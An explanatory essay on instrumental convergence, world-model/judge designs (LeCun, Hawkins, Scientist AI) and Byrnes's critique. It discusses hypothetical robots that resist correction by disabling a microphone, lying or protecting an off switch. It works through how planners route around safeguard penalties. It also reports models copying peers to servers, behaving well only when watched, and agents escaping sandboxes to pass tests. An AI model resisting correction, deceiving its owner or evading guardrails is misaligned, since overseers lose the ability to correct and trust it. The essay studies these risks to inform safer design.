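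In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, which its developers had released from different points in its training. OLMo first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check.

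| Stage of training | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25% |
| After pairs of answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% |
| Final model | 12% |

A quarter of the answers already showed the behaviour before any reinforcement learning, so that stage can't be its only source. Reinforcement learning first raised the rate, then lowered it. Between the first row and the last, 13 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36 to 22 per cent, but the researchers tested that model only at the beginning and end of this training.

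The peak is less certain than the final fall, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, compared with 88 per cent of the final model's answers. The scenarios measure what a model writes, not what it does with real tools.

A stable total rate of misbehaviour can hide a fall in one kind and a rise in another. *Peer preservation in LLMs* followed a different version of OLMo-3-7B through training and found that its total rate of misbehaviour to protect peers hardly changed. However, the model became less likely to copy peers to other servers and more likely to behave well only when it believed someone was watching.

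*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models learn human drives from text and that training on human feedback then amplifies those drives, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. This proposal is part of the paper's case for Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no preferences. OLMo's rate rose from 25 to 38 per cent when it learned from pairs of answers, which is loosely consistent with the proposal, but one model's scores can't establish the cause.

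The later fall does not refute the worry about training for long tasks either. Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for correct answers to maths or coding problems gives it little reason to gain resources or protect itself. Rewarding it for keeping a project running for weeks would give it much more reason to do both.

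## What it means to separate learning from valuing

If a model's knowledge and habits share the same weights, engineers have no obvious place to remove a reason for resisting shutdown. Separating learning from valuing is supposed to create such a place. But researchers apply the idea to at least four designs, and an argument that works for one design often fails for another.

In all four, it helps to think of an agent that scores each possible action like this:

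score(action) = sum over outcomes of p(outcome | action) × v(outcome)

The world model assigns an outcome a probability p, and the judge assigns it a value v. Separating learning from valuing means keeping whatever determines p apart from whatever determines v.

### Four designs

The simplest design has a learned world model that predicts outcomes, a judge that scores them, and a planner that uses the scores to choose an action before the system acts, as in model predictive control. In a strict version, the world model learns only from its own prediction errors and receives nothing from the judge. Hawkins and LeCun both favour designs of this kind.

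Engineers could build Russell's coffee robot this way, and its planner would still disable the off switch if doing so was cheap enough.

The judge also has to get its values from somewhere, such as a file or people's answers to questions, and an agent might tamper with that source. A second design therefore protects it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a way of learning values uninfluenceable if it fits this formula:

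P(R | history) = sum over environments of P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

R is a reward function, and the history is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's actions can help it discover which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines which reward function is right.

One example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one only reveals their shared opinion. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. A child who expects banking to be more rewarding will ask the mother.

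A third design is a predictor with no judge, which takes a question and returns a probability. Its training is consequence-invariant, meaning that developers never let the effects of its answers on the world influence how they update or select it. The main example is Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues.

A predictor without a judge may still not be neutral. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out that a classifier has a preference if its training artificially gives one class double weight. With the usual logarithmic loss, the classifier minimises its expected loss by reporting 2p/(1 + p) for an event in that class with true probability p, so it learns to report a 50 per cent chance as 67 per cent.

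The fourth design puts such a predictor inside a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that can take actions. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to succeed and how likely it is to cause harm. A guardrail blocks the actions whose estimated risk of harm is too high, and the scaffold chooses among the rest. The predictor still only makes predictions, but the whole system pursues a goal.

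| Design | What passes between the parts | Which of the four steps it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| World model, judge and planner | Possible actions, predicted outcomes and scores | None, though engineers can choose how the system ranks outcomes (step 1) |
| The same, with protected values | The same, plus evidence about the right values, which the agent can learn from but not steer | Step 3, but only for one means: influencing the source of its values |
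| Predictor alone | A question goes in and a probability comes out | Ranking outcomes (step 1) and choosing by rank (step 4) |
| Predictor in a scaffold | The scaffold sends questions about actions, and the predictor returns probabilities | Steps 1 and 4 inside the predictor; the scaffold puts both back, and the guardrail limits step 4 |

None of the designs is meant to remove the second step, foreseeing the effects of actions. A predictor that could not foresee these effects would be of little use as a guardrail.

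### Language-model agents

A coding agent built on a chatbot differs from the fourth design in how its model was trained, though both put a model inside a scaffold. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a network trained only to model human text has no goals as a predictor, but they add that instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or a scaffold can easily give it some. If a model was trained with rewards, asking it for a probability does not avoid this problem, because the rewards may have shaped that answer too.

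*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a conventional agent as two functions. One updates the agent's beliefs after each observation, and the other, an opaque policy, turns those beliefs into an action. The paper proposes splitting up the policy so that a separate moral module determines which actions are permissible and people can correct that module from outside. This is much harder in a language-model agent trained end to end, where one network performs both functions.

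### Beliefs and desires

The main philosophical reason to expect a clean split is that beliefs and desires are held to different standards. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. A world model is like the detective's record, and a judge is like the shopping list.

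*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, an introduction to the risks of AI modelled on the brain, applies a similar idea to the cortex. Learning to predict sensory input yields only statements about what is, and according to Hume's law, nobody can derive what ought to be from those alone. The post adds that MuZero, a game-playing system, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero.

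MuZero does not cleanly separate learning from valuing, however, because rewards also help train its world model. If its reward were always zero, it would have no goal, but it would also have almost no useful knowledge of the game.

Decision theory provides an argument against the split between learning and valuing. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) describes how to change an agent's probabilities and values together without changing its choices. In one version, the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, you multiply each outcome's probability by 1 plus its value, rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, and divide each outcome's value by 1 plus that value.

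Suppose a robot can go to a kitchen that always has tea or to a café that has coffee half the time and nothing the other half. The second column below shows the same robot after the rotation.

| | Original robot | Rotated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Value of nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Value of tea | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of coffee | 3 | 0.75 |
| Believed chance of coffee at the café | 50% | 80% |
| Score for the kitchen | 1 | 0.5 |
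| Score for the café | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The original robot values coffee three times as much as tea. The rotated robot values it one and a half times as much, but is far too optimistic about the café. Both go to the café and would make the same choice in every other case, so nobody could tell them apart from their choices alone.

Someone who could read the robots' forecasts could tell them apart. The café would have coffee on about fifty of a hundred visits, so the rotated robot's forecast of 80 per cent would be wrong. The argument therefore applies only to separating beliefs from values by observing behaviour, and a machine could still store the two separately. The argument also explains what went wrong with the classifier. Giving one class double weight multiplies its probability by 2 and rescales, just as the rotation multiplies probabilities by a number that depends on value.

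Some theories of the brain combine learning and valuing by design. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of turning a predictive model into an agent. Control as inference leaves the model of the world unbiased and adds a separate variable for whether each step was optimal. Active inference, which comes from neuroscience, puts the preferences into the model itself. An agent that likes to be warm predicts that it will be warm, then acts to make the prediction come true. Both methods can produce purposeful behaviour, so an engineer can separate learning from valuing but doesn't have to.

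### Evidence from animals

Experiments on salt give some support to a clean split between learning and valuing. Animals that learn that a sound or sight predicts an unpleasantly salty taste come to dislike the cue. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the cue becomes attractive once the animal runs short of sodium. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds that rats' responses to salt change this way even if they have never been short of sodium before and have had no chance to relearn its value. The animals seem to keep what they learned about the cue and apply a new value to it, much as an engineer might edit the reward column and leave the "next state" column alone.

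But reward also affects the brain's map of the world. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022) studied place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In mice that expected a reward, these cells over-represented the place where it would appear. When the mice stopped expecting it, they remained engaged with their surroundings, but the over-representation vanished and the whole map became less reliable from one trial to the next. Inhibiting a group of dopamine neurons had largely the same effect.

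Something similar happens in people. *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward* reports that rewards in a maze affected how well participants later remembered the locations of objects they had seen before the reward.

Brain regions specialise to some extent. *Lateral entorhinal cortex subpopulations represent experiential epochs surrounding reward* found cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex that signal approaching, consuming and leaving a reward, largely regardless of where the animal is. Activity in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex changes little around rewards. Yet inhibiting the lateral region slows the learning of a new reward location, so learning the way to a goal combines information about reward and location.

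The salt experiments are about how an animal uses something it has already learned, while the experiments on mice and people are about how memories form and last. An animal can therefore revalue a fact instantly even though reward helped determine which facts it remembers.

### How reward shapes what a machine learns

Even if engineers left out anything like dopamine, reward would still affect what a machine learns by affecting which data it gathers. If the sweeping robot always recharged when its battery was already full, it would never find out what happens when the battery is low. Dreamer 4's world model learned without rewards, but it learned from videos of people playing Minecraft, and the players' preferences affected that data because they mostly went where they wanted to go.

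Reward can also direct attention. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the configurator, a module in LeCun's design that prepares perception to pick out what matters for the current task. Training signals from the judge's scores can also pass back through the other modules.

Some designers go further and train the world model on the agent's own objective. The world model in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) learns to predict rewards and safety costs but not to reconstruct what the agent sees. This saves effort, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. If a coffee robot earns the same reward whether or not it spills coffee on the carpet, its world model may stop representing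 spills, and a judge added later could not penalise them.

Complete separation therefore looks unattainable for any system that gathers its own data for a purpose. How much this matters depends on how values influence the system. If they only affect which data it gathers, its knowledge will have gaps, like a map that shows only cafés. Those gaps could cause accidents, but they don't make the system rank outcomes or choose among them. Instrumental reasoning could return if values affected the probabilities the system assigns, as with the rotated robot, or if training favoured answers for their effects on people. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent the latter by training each predictor on a fixed dataset. What happens after developers deploy the predictor can enter only the dataset for a later training run, as an ordinary observation.

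### Separation in the diagram and in the weights

All four designs are diagrams of what engineers intended each part to do. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out which instrumental goals an agent might have. An agent has an instrumental reason to cause an event only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that event to its reward, though such a path doesn't guarantee that it has one. The paper considers only the objective that engineers give the agent, not whether a trained network might pursue a different one.

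A trained part of an agent can learn more than its label suggests. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The critic is a network trained only to estimate how much reward will follow from each state, so on a diagram of the agent it belongs on the valuing side.

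In Crafter, a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers froze the critic's weights, then edited game states only to add or remove a diamond and a pickaxe. They excluded states where the agent could have made the pickaxe on the spot. If the critic had merely associated diamonds with reward, adding a diamond would have raised its estimate with or without the pickaxe. In 96 per cent of cases, it gave the highest value to the state with both. In 82 per cent of cases, it also valued nearby water most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

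The critic predicts how much reward to expect but not what will happen next, so Naderi and colleagues are being generous when they conclude that it contains a world model. But it has clearly learned some of the game's rules, and replacing it with a new critic would therefore discard knowledge as well as values.

The opposite case, in which a network labelled as a world model or predictor contains preferences, is more worrying. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that preferences might form inside their predictor's weights, but argue that dangerous ones are very unlikely.

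Swapping parts directly tests whether learning is separate from valuing. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that different planners can use the same world model, and that the roles remain distinct even when developers train the parts together. But parts with distinct roles can still overlap in what they contain. Suppose engineers freeze the coffee robot's world model and install a judge that values only tea. If the separation holds in the weights, the robot should start fetching tea without retraining, and its forecasts should stay the same. If the robot can't find the tea, the old reward probably limited what it learned. If it still heads for the coffee machine, some of the old preference remains outside the judge.

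Editing inputs, as Naderi and colleagues did, can also test a predictor. Engineers could ask it for the probability that a bridge will hold, first when nothing depends on the answer and then when a high probability would keep the predictor in service. The two answers should match if the stakes carry no information about the bridge.

The engineers should also compare forecasts with events, to see whether the errors lean towards outcomes the system might favour. This works well for common events like coffee at the café, but poorly for the rare harms a guardrail has to catch. If the true probability of harm is 1 per cent and the predictor's estimate is 0.5 per cent, 200 cases would produce about two harms instead of the one predicted, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

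Researchers can also look for preferences inside the network, but according to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, a brain-like system would have millions of learned entries to examine. It would also keep learning as it ran, so researchers would have to repeat the search as the weights changed.

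## A learned world model steered by a separate judge

Hawkins and LeCun both want machines that learn a world model and use a separate judge to score outcomes. Hawkins takes the design from the brain, while LeCun also draws on control engineering, and both expect such machines to be safe if engineers take reasonable care. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of their account of intelligence but objects that neither has worked out what should go in the judge.

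### Hawkins's map

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex, a wrinkled outer sheet that is especially large in humans, and everything else, which he calls the old brain. He credits the neocortex with almost everything people call intelligence, including vision, language, mathematics and engineering. Its circuits look much alike in every region, which suggests to him that they all run the same learning algorithm on different data. A crocodile lives a complex life and cares for its young without a proper neocortex, but it has nothing close to human intelligence.

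The neocortex learns the map, which in Hawkins's view has no desires of its own. Desires come from the old brain, which he illustrates with an imagined conversation between the two. The old brain is hungry. The neocortex knows of two places that once had food, one reached by following a river and the other by crossing an open field where tigers live. It presents both routes without preferring either. An older region associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that in effect tell the neocortex to drop the second route.

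An engineer who copied only the neocortex would therefore get a model of the world without drives such as hunger and fear. Hawkins accepts that useful machines need goals, since robots sent to build on Mars would be useless if they sat idle. But he thinks engineers would have to add goals deliberately, and could add safety features at the same time. Some cars, for example, already brake for an obstacle even when the driver is pressing the accelerator.

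Hawkins also considers the fear that a machine would keep carrying out a request after people told it to stop. He thinks this requires two improbable things. First, the machine would have to accept the initial request and ignore all later ones, and he sees no reason why anyone would design it that way. Second, it would have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or be able to defeat every attempt to stop it in some other way, such as by threatening to launch nuclear weapons. People already guard against any one person having this kind of power by requiring more than one person to launch a missile.

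Many neuroscientists would object to the division between old and new brain. Birds and reptiles have a structure related to the neocortex, and human thought also depends on older regions such as the thalamus. Byrnes keeps the idea of two parts but divides them differently. One part learns from scratch and includes the neocortex, hippocampus and amygdala. The other steers it and includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. Hawkins's argument about machines still holds with this correction, because engineers can put the boundary wherever they like.

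### LeCun's architecture

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, describes a similar machine in much more detail. LeCun expected that getting the whole design to work would take many years. The main parts are as follows, with a coffee robot as the example.

| Part | What it does | In a coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from the sensors | Locates the cup, the kitchen and any people |
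| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions | Predicts where the cup would end up |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores the immediate discomfort of a state by a fixed rule | Gives a high cost to a collision or a low battery |
| Critic | Learns to predict later intrinsic costs | Learns that a tilted cup often leads to a spill |
| Actor | Searches for actions with a low predicted cost | Chooses a route and a grip |
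| Configurator | Adjusts the other parts to suit the task | Sets them up for coffee, or for tea |

The intrinsic cost and the critic together make up the judge, and the actor is the planner. A short-term memory also records states and their costs. LeCun uses costs where reinforcement learning uses rewards, so lower numbers are better. The cost of a state s is

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s) + v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

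The IC terms are the fixed intrinsic costs, and the TC terms are the critic's learned costs. The configurator sets the weights u and v, which lets the robot concentrate on different subgoals at different times.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on. The world model starts from the present state and predicts each later one:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

The actor then looks for the sequence that minimises the summed cost:

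C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Suppose a robot can take two routes to the kitchen. The shorter route crosses a wet floor, and its three steps have predicted penalties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, for a total of 0.8. The longer route has a predicted penalty of 0.2 at each of three steps, for a total of 0.6. The robot therefore starts on the longer route, then plans again after the first action, as in model predictive control.

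LeCun wants every part to be differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in an action would change the total cost. The actor can then adjust all the actions in a sequence to lower the cost, instead of finding good sequences by guesswork. Planning is still slow, so the machine can also train a policy to imitate the planner's choices and later act on that policy without looking ahead. The policy could then repeat a trick that the planner once worked out.

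LeCun gives the machine several built-in drives, including a kind of pain when something overloads its body, hunger when its energy runs low, and curiosity. He also suggests social drives that would make human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He argues that neither learning nor outside interference should be able to alter the intrinsic cost, the module that encodes these drives, because the machine's behaviour might otherwise drift.

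Byrnes points out that hunger, pain and curiosity all work against human control. A robot that is penalized for low energy has a reason to secure its power supply, and one that is penalized for damage has a reason to keep away from people who might damage it. LeCun had once told the BBC that robots would not have human drives such as hunger and self-preservation, according to a magazine passage he quotes in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Giving the robot hunger is less of a reversal than it sounds, because that hunger is little more than a battery reading. But including the reading in the cost function is enough to give the robot an ongoing reason to obtain electricity.

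Engineers could delete these drives, but Byrnes doubts that this would help much, because the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and even an ordinary goal, such as designing a better solar cell, would lead it to pursue many of the same subgoals.

### Objective-driven AI in 2026

LeCun is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company he set up to build such machines. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, adds guardrail costs to the design. The task cost scores the final predicted state, while the guardrail costs score the states along the way, so a plan that ends well can still fail because of an earlier state.

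For long tasks, he proposes a hierarchy of planners in which each level has its own guardrails and sets subgoals for the level below. In his example, someone in an office at New York University wants to get to Paris. The top level's goal is to reduce the distance to Paris, the next level's goal is to get to the airport, and the goals of lower levels include going down to the street and finding a taxi.

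In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said he believes this approach makes machines controllable and safe by design, whereas developers of language models have to rely on fine-tuning. He goes further in a statement rejecting Bengio's case for AI without goals, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). There he writes that a system should be unable to do anything except fulfil the goals people give it, within its guardrails. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he predicts that people will remain the boss of AI systems even when those systems are better than people at research.

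Recent incidents have not changed LeCun's mind. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames badly designed sandboxes for the attack on Hugging Face. Sandboxes are closed environments, and these should have contained OpenAI's agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told her. Russell could say the same, since the agents broke in to help themselves pass their tests. LeCun is right that a better sandbox might have stopped them, but it would not have removed their reason for trying to get out.

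### Tea instead of coffee

Byrnes tests Hawkins's design on Russell's coffee robot. The robot's judge favours futures in which the coffee arrives and has no other criterion. Before the robot has fetched the coffee, its owner walks over to ask for tea instead.

1. The world model predicts that the robot will hear the order, that its judge will then favour tea, and that the coffee will never arrive.
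2. Nobody has changed the judge yet, so it still scores futures by whether the coffee arrives. It gives this one a bad score.
3. The planner tries other actions, including switching off the microphone.
4. The world model predicts that the robot will then miss the order and fetch the coffee. The judge gives this future a good score, so the robot switches off its microphone.

No part of the robot contains a drive to survive or a rule against accepting new orders. Hawkins is right that the map has no motives, and in this example it only makes correct predictions. The problem arises when a planner uses those predictions to choose actions that a judge will rate highly.

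The example also answers Hawkins's question about why anyone would design a machine that accepts one request and ignores the next. Nobody has to design it that way, because a robot whose only goal is coffee will avoid hearing a request for tea. It can do this by disabling its own microphone, which doesn't require control of the world's transport. Hawkins's point about resources is still a good objection to the much larger claim that such a robot could hold out against everyone who tried to stop it.

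Step 1 assumes that the world model can predict a change in the robot's own goal. The simplest version of LeCun's planner might not predict one, because it scores a fixed sequence of movements on the assumption that the robot will carry out all of them. It would predict that walking to the kitchen, filling a cup and walking back ends with coffee whether or not somebody speaks on the way, so switching off the microphone would not improve the plan's score. If somebody then asked for tea, the robot would hear the order, the configurator would change the costs, and the next plan would be for tea.

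An off switch is different because a robot without power can't carry out the rest of its movements, and a good world model would predict this. Even the simple planner would therefore have a reason to protect the switch.

Byrnes's problem could also return once the planner works with larger steps, as in LeCun's hierarchy, such as "fetch the coffee". In records of past errands, this step would usually fail if the owner changed the order halfway, and a world model trained on those records would learn to predict the failure. The simple planner is safe from this particular problem because it doesn't predict such failures, and engineers who want it to manage long tasks have good reason to change that.

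Planners of roughly this kind already exist. LeCun's slides include LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours of unlabelled video, and a further version then learned to predict the effects of a robot's actions. DINO-WM takes pictures of the present scene and the desired one, then searches for actions that bring the predicted final state close to the second picture. Avoiding a person would help it only if its world model predicted that the person would make the final state match that picture less closely.

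The shutdown and blackmail experiments described earlier used language models, so they can't settle how such planners would behave. A direct test would be fairly simple. Experimenters could train a planner's world model on recordings in which people sometimes replace the target picture halfway through, and give the robot a shutter for its camera. They could then compare how often it closes the shutter when it expects a new target with how often it does so when it expects the same one again. If Byrnes is right, planners that can predict how a new target would affect their own actions should close the shutter clearly more often when they expect one.

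### Plans the judge does not understand

The coffee robot's judge only has to recognise coffee, which is easy. Byrnes asks what engineers would put in the judge of a robot building a colony on Mars. If the judge were another intelligent machine that understood the world, it would need motives of its own, and engineers would have to solve the same problem again for the judge. He therefore expects them to use fairly simple code.

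But a simple judge has to score plans involving things it doesn't represent. Suppose the colony needs a machine that makes oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, which the colony doesn't have. The robot has to think up ways to get some, and its judge has to give the promising ideas higher scores even though it has no representation of a lubricant.

In Byrnes's solution, the judge stores values and passes them backwards along the plan. It starts with a good score for the colony. When the world model represents the oxygen machine as a step towards the colony, the judge stores a good score for that pattern too, then for the gear, and then for the lubricant. These stored scores let the robot work on the lubricant without going through the whole chain of reasons each time. Byrnes believes the human brain does something similar.

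One commenter suggested that the judge could be a neural network that had learned to recognise patterns and needed no motives of its own, and Byrnes was open to this. LeCun's critic is a network of this sort. In its simplest form, it learns by comparing its score for a remembered state with the intrinsic cost that the robot met some time later, and making the squared difference as small as possible:

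[IC(later state) − TC(remembered state)]²

The critic saves a lot of planning, but it can also turn a means into something the robot pursues for its own sake. Suppose a failed coffee errand has an intrinsic cost of 1. The robot remembers 100 errands through an empty corridor, one of which failed, and 100 through a busy corridor, 20 of which failed because people changed their orders. A critic that minimises the squared error scores each corridor at its average cost, which is 0.01 for the empty corridor and 0.2 for the busy one.

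The planner will now accept up to 0.19 of extra cost to use the empty corridor, even on a day when nobody has an order to give. The robot has learned to avoid people even when it doesn't predict an interruption.

The robot could keep this habit after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the office stops allowing people to change their orders, so the busy corridor becomes as reliable as the empty one. If the robot then ran another 100 errands there without a failure, the average would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and keep falling. But because the robot avoids the busy corridor, it seldom collects the evidence that would correct the score.

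Byrnes calls this mismatch between the stored values and the judge's original rule inner misalignment, and he uses Hawkins as an example. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, which acts as its judge, and presents this as an excellent idea. Byrnes finds it odd that Hawkins looks forward to overriding his own judge but is so confident that machines won't override theirs. LeCun's design offers some protection because the fixed intrinsic cost keeps correcting the critic, but this correction happens only in situations the robot encounters.

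Outer misalignment is a fault in the original rule. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and whose judge favours only a higher share price. It makes good business decisions for a year or two while working out how to break into the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. Its stored values could match the rule perfectly and still be disastrous.

LeCun's social drives are meant to prevent this sort of outcome, but he describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and label each frame for things like praise or pain. Engineers train a network on the labels, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. This network might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds, on heroin drips, thanking the robot for keeping the drips running. It might give an even better score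 to a film of happy people that the robot had edited to maximize that score.

These examples are far-fetched, but a planner does tend to find the judge's mistakes, because it searches for whatever the judge scores best. Suppose the judge gives a good score to one bad plan in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent. If the planner considers 100 bad plans, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will get a good score. With 1,000 bad plans, it is almost certain. So a judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary video can still lead a planner to choose a bad plan when the planner considers thousands of unusual futures.

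Another commenter thought Byrnes had a detail wrong, and that the intrinsic cost would receive the world model's internal description of a scene instead of raw video. This creates a different problem, because the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed, but the same internal pattern may come to represent something else as the world model learns.

### Safeguard terms

LeCun gave his main answer to this worry in the 2019 debate, before he published the architecture. He said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes. The architecture can include such terms, since Meta AI lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among its intrinsic costs.

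We can test how well this works by adding a safeguard to the coffee robot. The owner is on the way to ask for tea. A future without coffee carries a penalty of 1, and the engineers have added a penalty of 5 for switching off the microphone.

| Plan | No coffee | Effort | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen, then fetch tea | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off the microphone | 0 | 0.01 | 5 | 5.01 |
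| Run the coffee grinder while the owner is talking | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Announce that the tea has run out | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Leave by the back door before the owner arrives | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The penalty works as intended, and the robot leaves its microphone on, but it runs the grinder instead. Raising the penalty from 5 to 5,000 would make no difference, because running the grinder doesn't incur it.

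The engineers could penalise the result instead of the method, with a penalty of 5 whenever somebody gives an order that the robot doesn't hear. This covers both the microphone and the grinder. But if the robot falsely announces that the tea has run out, or is gone when the owner arrives, the owner may never give the order, and no penalty applies. The robot now chooses the lie, at 0.03.

A broader penalty could block these routes too, but it could also prevent ordinary errands. Suppose the robot receives a penalty of 5 whenever it is out of its owner's earshot. Fetching coffee from the kitchen would then incur a penalty of at least 5, while failing to fetch it would incur a penalty of only 1, so the robot would never leave the room. The engineers need a penalty that applies to every way of getting round the owner's wishes but not to ordinary errands. To apply it, the judge would have to recognise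 interference with someone's wishes in situations that nobody had described to it, and Byrnes thinks a simple judge would lack the kind of understanding this requires.

Richard Mallah made a similar objection in the debate. He argued that there are too many caveats to add them all to an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

LeCun has recently said that the system *must* obey its guardrails, which suggests a strict constraint rather than a penalty. A strict constraint has an advantage over a fixed desire to obey, because no amount of coffee can outweigh it. But a ban on switching off the microphone would still let the robot run the grinder. The constraint also applies to the states the world model predicts, so if a prediction is wrong, the robot can break the rule while following a plan that appeared to comply.

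Guardrails should work best when they depend on something a machine can measure directly. LeCun's paper suggests a high penalty for wielding dangerous tools, and engineers could similarly limit the speed of a robot's arm near people. A factory robot has a small set of movements, so engineers could probably check most of the ways it might get around such a limit.

This becomes much harder for a machine that can talk, use computers and invent its own plans. LeCun prefers objectives to programmed behaviour partly because an agent with an objective can adapt to unexpected obstacles. The same ability could let it plan around a safeguard that blocks one route to the coffee.

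Byrnes makes the same point about a safeguard that stops a robot from copying itself. A simple program could block attempts to copy the robot's code, but a robot with a reason to copy itself would look for ways round the block and would be more intelligent than the program. Byrnes would install the safeguard anyway, especially while the robot is still learning and might do damage by accident. He expects the safeguard to keep working later only if the robot's own motives favour it, in which case the robot would repair it if it broke.

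### Correcting the objective later

LeCun does not expect engineers to think of every safeguard in advance. In the debate, he said they need a way to add terms to a machine's objective when it behaves badly, much as people use education and laws to correct one another. He thinks correcting machines will be easier, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

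Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He said it was fortunate that the company could reset it.

Both sides have a case. People make most technology safe by correcting faults after they appear, and LeCun mentions early jet airliners that lost their wings. This works when people notice the fault in time, can repair the damage, and can get at the machine. Facebook's system presumably had no model of the engineers who changed its objective, so it had no means of resisting them. The coffee robot has a model of its owner, and a new safeguard term would affect it much as the order for tea does. If its world model predicts that the new term will prevent the coffee from arriving, its current judge will give the correction a bad score.

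LeCun's architecture also makes correction less straightforward than he suggested in 2019. He said then that people would be able to modify a machine's intrinsic objective directly, but the 2022 paper says nothing outside the machine should modify it. Perhaps he means that the objective stays fixed while the machine is running and engineers can replace it when the machine is off. Engineers could also retrain the critic, which fits his remark in the debate that part of the objective should be trainable so that people can teach the machine to behave.

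The configurator raises a further problem because it sets the weights on the costs. Suppose a guardrail term has a value of 5 and missing coffee costs 1. The guardrail term outweighs the coffee cost at a weight of 1, but at a weight of 0.001 it adds only 0.005, and the robot will ignore it even though the fixed rule hasn't changed. An engineer could prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights, but LeCun doesn't say whether he would. He calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the design and leaves open how it would choose subgoals.

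Bengio suggested that future systems might be clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real examples from fakes produced by another network. Bengio replied that such critics tend to be biased, and that training the network that produces the fakes against a fixed discriminator doesn't work. Normally the two networks improve together. An intrinsic cost that never changes looks a lot like a fixed discriminator, because the planner searches for plans that fool it.

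### Repairs to the judge

Byrnes does not think the design is hopeless, and he sees one clear advantage over a language model, which is that the world model and the learned values are separate components. Engineers may be unable to interpret the numbers inside either one, but they know where each component is, what it is for and how it changes.

If researchers learned to interpret the critic, they could check directly which futures it rates highly and compare these with what they wanted. This would reveal errors in either the original rule or the stored values, so the intrinsic cost would no longer have to be perfect. It would also reveal the coffee robot's dislike of busy corridors, if somebody recognised the pattern.

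A second repair is to penalise plans that take the machine far from the situations in its training, where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Byrnes thinks this idea may have merit, but he has not found a version that works. The obvious versions would stop the machine from learning new things or making discoveries, which is much of the reason for building it.

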